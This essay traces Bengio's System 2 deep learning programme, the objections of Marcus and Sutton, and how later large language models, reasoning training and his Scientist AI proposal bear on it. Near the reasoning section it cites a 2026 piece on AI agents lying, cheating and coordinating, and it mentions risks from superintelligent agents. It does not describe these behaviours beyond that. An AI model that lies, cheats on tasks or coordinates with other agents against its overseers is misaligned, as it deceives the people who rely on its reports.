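| Accuracy, 16 × 16 pixels | 90.0% | 84.5% | 91.2% |
| Accuracy, 19 × 19 pixels | 73.4% | 52.2% | 51.6% |
| Accuracy, 24 × 24 pixels | 38.1% | 21.9% | 22.9% |

The transformer, a network built mainly from attention, matched the modular network on small images but fell behind on larger ones. This is the pattern Bengio hoped for. Still, 38.1% accuracy is poor for a task with ten possible answers, and the modular network's advantage depended on how many modules were active. With five of the six active, accuracy on the two larger sizes was 43.1% and 22.1%, no better overall than the LSTM. A version with only one module, which could still attend to its own memory, had a copying error of just 0.2. Much of the improvement over the LSTM on the copying task may therefore have come from attention rather than the division into modules.

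Goyal and colleagues also trained the network to predict the motion of four bouncing balls and tested it with six to eight, where it again did better than an LSTM. Early in training, the active modules matched the positions of the balls, but the match weakened later. The researchers suggested this was because a ball in predictable motion doesn't need constant attention.

*Is a Modular Architecture Enough?* (2022) tested whether modules really specialise by training about 20,000 models on artificial tasks with known rules. Modules that matched the rules perfectly brought large benefits, especially when there were many rules. Modules that had to find their own roles during training specialised badly and beat undivided networks only by a modest margin.

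In the keynote, Bengio showed the results on Atari video games. Goyal and colleagues had taken a standard game-playing program, replaced its LSTM with the modules, and kept every other setting the same. Their table of scores covers 41 games, with three runs per game. The modular version scored higher in 35 games, lower in five and the same in one. In Demon Attack, the average score rose from 26,320 to 230,324, but in Kangaroo it fell from 13,000 to 1,800.

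This is their broadest result, but it provides little evidence about generalisation because the program trained and played on the same games. Goyal and colleagues argued that an agent's data changes as it gets better, so generalisation should speed up learning. That is plausible, though an agent could also learn faster for other reasons. They also tried transferring what the network had learned to 12 other games. This helped in nine, compared with three for the LSTM, and they called the result very preliminary.

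All these tasks were small, even for 2019. The images of digits had fewer than 600 pixels, and the networks that processed them had around 600 units of memory. The main test on ordinary human data was translation from English to German. The models were trained on news and parliamentary text and tested on recorded talks. The modular network scored 23.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, against 22.9 for a transformer and 21.3 for an LSTM.

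### Marcus wanted explicit symbols

Twelve days after the keynote, Bengio debated Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist at New York University, in Montreal. In Synced's *The Debate of the Next Decade* (2020), Marcus said the question was whether big data and deep learning alone are enough for artificial general intelligence. Bengio had just told NeurIPS that more data might not be enough, so they disagreed mostly about what to add.

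Marcus had argued since the 1990s that neural networks lack operations on variables. In one of his examples, a network learns to copy binary numbers from examples that are all even, so they all end in 0. When it gets an odd number, it still puts a 0 at the end. A person quickly works out the rule "repeat whatever comes in", which applies to any input. Marcus wanted systems to have operations on variables from the start, in a hybrid of neural networks and explicit symbol manipulation.

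Bengio wanted much the same abilities. His slides list systematic generalisation, knowledge in small exchangeable pieces, and the manipulation of variables and references as things to take from symbolic AI. He hoped to get them from attention, which can copy a value from one place to another whatever the value is. But the copying experiment tested the network on longer delays and not on unseen digits, so it doesn't address Marcus's example.

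According to AIhub's *Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus debate AI* (2020), Bengio and Marcus found common ground on hybrid systems but differed over terminology and history. The terminology affected the argument. In MIT Technology Review's *Gary Marcus and Danny Lange*, Marcus recalled Bengio saying that deep learning's only commitment was to be neurologically based. Under such a broad definition, attention over named variables is still deep learning, though Marcus could reasonably call it symbol manipulation. The remaining practical question is whether training can produce reliable operations on variables or engineers have to build them in.

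### Sutton thought built-in knowledge would lose

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, made the opposite objection in "The Bitter Lesson", an essay from March 2019. He argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision had repeatedly built their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation, above all search and learning, eventually did better. Sutton warned against building in simple ideas about things like objects, space and multiple agents. His objection applies directly to Bengio's programme, which relied on ideas about objects and agents, many of them taken from how people seem to think.

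Part of the reply is that no learner works without priors, so the methods that scaled well have them too. Goyal and Bengio point to depth, attention, and convolution, which applies the same feature detector at every position in an image. The point is fair, but these priors are much less specific than one that divides the world into causes and mechanisms.

Goyal and Bengio's more interesting reply treats a prior as "training data in disguise". A good prior can replace a large, possibly exponentially large, amount of data, so more data can also make up for a missing prior. Goyal and Bengio accept that even good priors may help less on very large datasets, where the flaws of imperfect priors also show most. They therefore recommend testing priors in new situations with few examples. The disagreement with Sutton then depends on how often a system trained on enormous amounts of data will still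 meet situations its training did not prepare it for, which small experiments could not settle.

### The programme on paper

Goyal and Bengio published a written version of the programme in 2020 and later revised it. It sets out the priors they wanted to add to deep learning, including the sparse factor graph and the localised change hypothesis. They contrast two equations to show the kind of knowledge they wanted. E = mc² holds whatever else changes in the world, whereas a rule that a country's output grows by 5% a year may fit the data just as well for a while but fails once conditions change.

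A learner should therefore separate what stays the same from what changes, and learn the two at different speeds. It can learn mechanisms that hold everywhere slowly, since it will use them for the rest of its life, but it should adapt quickly to whatever differs in the present situation. Practice also moves knowledge from System 2 to System 1. Someone studying a foreign language first applies the grammar rules slowly and deliberately, then speaks fluently and may forget the rules.

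Another prior is that explanations involve short causal chains, even when the events are far apart in time. A person who finds the front door unlocked in the evening can connect this directly with leaving in a hurry that morning, without going through everything in between. Training a network to make such direct links also eases a problem Bengio worked on in the 1990s, in which the training signal fades as it passes back through many steps.

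Goyal and Bengio wanted researchers to train and test systems in changing environments where a learner can act, instead of on large fixed datasets. They thought the field had made much progress on learning to represent objects but needed much more on the other priors. How to combine all the priors efficiently in one system was still an open question.

They are less consistent about scale. They write in the introduction that more data and computing power are "important but insufficient" without additional priors, but in the conclusion, citing Sutton, they list scaling up neural networks as another way to narrow the gap with human cognition.

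## Did AI turn out to need what Bengio said was missing?

After 2019, AI companies ran the experiment that was too big for Bengio's laboratory by training ever larger networks on ever more data, mostly without the priors he had proposed. We can now check which of the abilities he thought were missing appeared anyway.

### Features learned from text

A large language model is usually a transformer that first learns to predict text. Its developers cut the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the network gives a probability to every possible next token. Training lowers the network's average error. For each token the error is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next. A probability of 50% gives an error of 0.69, and a probability of 5% gives 3.0.

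Nobody tells the network which features to use, but it will predict the next word of "She grew up in Lyon, so her first language was" better if its features record that Lyon is in France and that the next word should be a language. Bengio had worked on this idea since 2000. His early language model gave each word a learned list of numbers, as he recalled in *A Deep Learning Journey* (2022), a set of slides for new researchers. This let the model apply what it learned from one sentence to sentences with similar words.

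Today's leading models get most of their knowledge of the world from data nobody labelled for the purpose, much as Bengio had hoped. But text is unusually helpful data, because its writers have already discovered high-level concepts and put them into words. Bengio wanted networks to discover those concepts themselves from raw inputs such as pixels. He said something similar in 2019 about the category names attached to photographs.

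### Are the features disentangled?

Anthropic researchers looked for such concepts inside their company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). Their method expresses the network's activity as a combination of a few features from a very large learned dictionary. When the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active on the way to the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model's answer changed to Sacramento.

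They also asked for the opposite of "small" in several languages. They found separate groups of features for the operation (finding an opposite), the word it applied to and the language of the answer, and they could swap one group and leave the others in place. This is close to what Bengio meant by disentangling. However, the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

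The dictionaries are also somewhat arbitrary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries of about 131,000 features on the same part of one language model. Dictionaries with different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. Locatello and colleagues had found a similar dependence on chance in 2018. But Paulo and Belrose used the same language model each time, so their result mainly casts doubt on the dictionaries as a tool for reading the model's features.

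With artificial data, researchers know the true factors in advance. Shai and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained transformers to predict sequences produced by several hidden processes running side by side. For five processes with three states each, tracking the probability of every joint state takes 3^5 − 1 = 242 numbers, while tracking each process separately takes 5 × 2 = 10. When the processes were independent given the sequence so far, the transformers learned to track them separately. Early in training, they tended to do this even when the processes were linked, which made their predictions somewhat less accurate.

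So ordinary training seems to push transformers towards separating factors, even without an objective designed for it. It is much harder to establish whether a large model's features match the real causes of its data, as Bengio wanted.

### New combinations of familiar concepts

In 2019 networks often failed when familiar words appeared in new combinations. Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, showed that a standard transformer could do much better when trained on a long series of small artificial languages. Each language had its own word meanings, so the transformer had to work them out from a few examples and then combine them. On new problems it gave the fully systematic answer 82% of the time, compared with 81% for people. It still failed completely on a test that required longer outputs than those in training.

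Yuan and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test on a larger language model in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*. They taught it individual operations on strings of letters, each under a meaningless name, and then rewarded it for correctly applying two in a row. It learned to combine operations in ways it had not practised, including chains of more than two. Training the model to imitate correct solutions to the same problems did not have this effect.

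*OMEGA* (Sun and colleagues, 2025) reported a less encouraging result in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on separate skills made models better at harder versions of the same problems, but brought only limited gains on problems that combined the skills. The three studies suggest that a network has to practise combining things and can then go some way beyond what it practised. Bengio was right that this ability needed special attention, but a change in training achieved much of what he had hoped to get from modules and named variables.

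### Learning to reason in steps

A model trained only to predict text can write out a solution step by step, but it has not been trained directly to get the answer right. Reinforcement learning provides that training. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), Bengio describes how the model trains on problems whose answers can be checked and learns to talk to itself in a private "chain of thought" before answering.

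The Chinese company DeepSeek published an influential version of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Training repeats four steps:

1. The model writes several attempts at the same problem, for example 16.
2. A program checks the final answers and gives each attempt a score, such as 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. The program subtracts the average score from each score and divides by the standard deviation. If four of the 16 attempts are right, each of these gets +1.73 and each of the others gets −0.58.
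4. Training makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely.

DeepSeek first tried this without showing the model any worked examples of reasoning. The model's accuracy on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to over 70%, and its chains of thought grew longer. It also began to recheck its own steps, although nobody had programmed it to.

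AI models have become much more capable since then. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The proof also settles two other central conjectures of analysis in every dimension. The evaluation group METR (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that public models now succeed half the time on tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

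These tasks had answers that could be checked, like the problems used in training. But Epoch AI, a research group, tried six recent models on tasks from its own work, and reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) that none met the standard it expects of its employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. In research tasks the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. The standard is high, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. Still, System 2 is meant for going back over a first attempt, and the models seem to do this less well when no program can score the result.

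### System 2, or just scale?

On one reading, these systems confirm Bengio's diagnosis. Predicting text gave models fluent intuition, but they became reliable at hard problems only when they worked through them in steps. Those steps are slow, sequential and mostly expressed in words, which is how Bengio had described System 2. At each step the model selects a single token out of perhaps 100,000, and all its later computation can use that token. This resembles the global workspace, a narrow channel whose contents are available to the whole network. The model accesses earlier tokens through attention, which Bengio helped to introduce, and learns from reward which thoughts are useful, as he had suggested in 2017.

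On the other reading, Bengio named an ability that everyone wanted but was wrong about how to get it. Developers trained a general-purpose network on a vast amount of text and rewarded correct answers, and habits such as checking its work emerged, as one would expect from Sutton's objection to built-in knowledge. They didn't have to discover causal variables, build a sparse factor graph or divide the network into mechanisms. Even the chain of thought needed little new machinery, because a language model could already produce text and use it as input.

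The two readings are compatible to a large extent, since one is about what a system has to do and the other about how engineers get it to do it. They conflict over Bengio's more specific proposals, and there the record favours scale:

| Bengio's proposal | Do leading systems use it? |
|---|---|
| Distributed features learned in many layers | Yes |
| Attention with queries, keys and values | Yes |
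| A sequence of thoughts, mostly in words | Yes, as chains of thought |
| Reward as a guide to useful thoughts | Yes |
| Only a few modules active at a time | Partly, in networks with "experts" |
| A working memory of a handful of elements | No, a model can attend to very long texts |
| A sparse factor graph of named variables | No |
| Separate modules for causal mechanisms | No |
| Speed of adaptation as a clue to causes | No |

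Companies keep many details of their best models secret, so the table relies on published designs. The entry about experts is the most debatable. In the network behind DeepSeek-R1, most layers send each token to eight of 256 small sub-networks, called experts, plus one that is always active. This resembles the modular networks of 2019, but its main purpose is to save computation, and nothing makes each expert correspond to a mechanism in the world.

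Bengio could reply that systems with his priors might need far less data or make fewer odd mistakes. That may be true, but nobody has shown it at the scale of a leading model. Some researchers still think something is missing, and they have a lot of funding, according to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*.

### Bengio before and after ChatGPT

The slides Bengio presented on 28 November 2022, two days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, are a good record of what he believed just before the evidence changed. He labelled System 1 "Current DL" and System 2 "DL 2.0", and suggested that the gap between AI and human intelligence might have a single cause, which was that AI had "not yet mastered" a kind of computation that people associate with conscious thought. The weaknesses he listed and the remedies he proposed were still largely those of his 2019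 programme.

In the same slides, Bengio warned that ego can blind scientists and noted that he had changed his mind several times. He soon changed it again. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023), he wrote that he first looked for ChatGPT's failures and found incoherent answers, which suggested it was still far from System 2. Within a month or two he was impressed. He thought GPT-4, released in March 2023, showed progress on System 2, although probably "nothing fundamentally changed in the underlying design principles" and the model just had more computing power and longer training or better data.

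This is a striking admission from someone who had spent years arguing that those principles lacked something, but Bengio still didn't think scale was enough. In another post from 2023, *Scaling in the service of reasoning & model-based ML*, he and his student Edward Hu accepted that scaling works very well and warned against building in knowledge at its expense, but thought more scaling was unlikely to fix factual errors and unpredictable behaviour. One of their reasons was a contest that had collected tasks on which larger models did worse. This evidence was already weakening. In *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022), Wei and colleagues had tested a still larger model on 11 such tasks and found that only four kept getting worse with size.

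Their more interesting argument used the game of Go. A few rules describe the game completely, but playing it at champion level takes a very large network. Bengio and Hu therefore wanted to separate a compact world model, which holds the knowledge, from a large inference machine, which learns to find good answers quickly. The world model must be small because real data is limited, but the inference machine can be huge because it can train on any number of questions that the system generates and checks against the world model. A language model combines the two in one network, so it may learn an overcomplicated model of the world.

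To train the inference machine, Bengio's group developed generative flow networks, or GFlowNets. A GFlowNet builds an answer piece by piece, as one might build a molecule atom by atom, and produces each answer with a probability proportional to its score. If three explanations score 6, 3 and 1, the network should propose them 60%, 30% and 10% of the time, whereas a system that only maximised the score would always propose the first. Bengio valued this because the available evidence often fits several explanations. In a 2023 talk, *GFlowNets for Bayesian Inference*, he still presented scaling up such methods as a way to reach System 2 deep learning.

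As a short-term step, Bengio and Hu also suggested having language models generate an "inner voice" that helps explain the words before and after it. Chains of thought turned out to be rather like this, though developers mostly train them to reach correct answers, not to explain text.

Bengio's timeline changed more than his theory. He had thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, but in August 2023 he put it at 5 to 20 years with 90% confidence. In his *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), he told a US Senate subcommittee that Hinton and LeCun had revised their estimates too. He shortened his own partly because of the progress of language models and partly because he thought his new approach might close the System 2 gap.

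Goyal and Bengio had described the hypothesis that a few principles, rather than an encyclopaedic list of tricks, could explain intelligence, and the case for it has since grown stronger. In 2023 Bengio wrote that the evidence of recent decades supported it, because the rules by which networks learn are much simpler than the resulting networks. Large language models are a strong example, even if they use fewer of his principles than he expected.

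### Measuring the remaining gap

In October 2025 Bengio and many co-authors, led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, published *A Definition of AGI*. The paper defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. This fits Bengio's view that no learner is completely general, because the standard is human ability and not every possible task. The paper takes ten abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence and gives each a weight of 10%.

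| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
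| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

The reasoning score rose from zero to 7% in about two and a half years, so the ability Bengio had worried about most was no longer the weakest. GPT-5 instead scored zero on storing new long-term memories, because using the model doesn't change its weights. The total is a crude measure. The researchers chose to count each ability equally, and they pointed out that a system with 90% overall but no lasting memory would still be badly impaired. The models tested are also now more than a year old.

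### Scientist AI

Bengio calls his own alternative Scientist AI. He, Cohen and colleagues set it out in February 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. It has the two parts from the 2023 post: a world model that generates theories to explain data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both are supposed to track their own uncertainty.

The proposal follows Bayesian reasoning, in which a theory gains credibility by being short and by making the observed data likely:

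P(theory | data) ∝ 2^(−length in bits) × P(data | theory).

For example, if one theory is 10 bits longer than another but makes the data 2^15 times as likely, the longer theory is favored by 2^5, or 32 to 1. A system that follows this rule keeps the rival theory and averages over both when it makes a prediction.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in April 2026, Bengio explained how a system might learn this from ordinary text. Most sentences in the training data are marked as things somebody said, and far fewer, such as proved theorems, are marked as facts. The network has to explain why people said what they did by proposing hidden statements about the world and giving each a probability. Given a claim that the Earth is flat, it must estimate both whether the Earth is flat and what else might lead someone to say so. Even many such claims need not lead it to conclude that the Earth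 is flat, because a group's false belief may explain them better, given other evidence.

Much of this comes from Bengio's earlier programme. The network still infers hidden causes behind its data, and the consciousness prior also used statements about the world with probabilities attached. But he no longer calls for a special architecture. He told 80,000 Hours that developers could use transformers or "whatever works best", and change only the training objective and how they present the data. The hidden variables are now sentences in ordinary language, so the system no longer has to form its high-level concepts from scratch. That makes the plan much more practical than the 2017 version, though in April Bengio was still planning a first rough version, and the case for it was mainly mathematical.

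### How close does he think human-level AI is?

In October 2025 Bengio wrote that frontier AI could reach or surpass human level "within just a few years". He expressed more doubt in January 2026. Business Today's *Human-Level AI In Just 5 Years?* (2026) reported that he described possibilities ranging from AI that can do most human tasks within five years to slower progress if the technology hits unforeseen limits.

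By September, Bengio was writing that the models already had more encyclopaedic knowledge than any individual human, and he was considering what would happen as their abilities kept growing. In an October 2026 letter to AI researchers, he called the companies' pace towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, "relentless". In late 2026, he seems to think human-level AI may well be only a few years away, although he still allows for unforeseen obstacles.
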